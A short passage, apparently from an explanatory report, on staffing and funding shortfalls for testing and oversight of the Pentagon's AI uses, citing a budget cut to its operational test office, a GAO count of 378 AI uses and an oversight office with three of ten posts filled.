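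Testing also requires staff and money. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) that the department had 378 AI uses as of February. That month, the office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).
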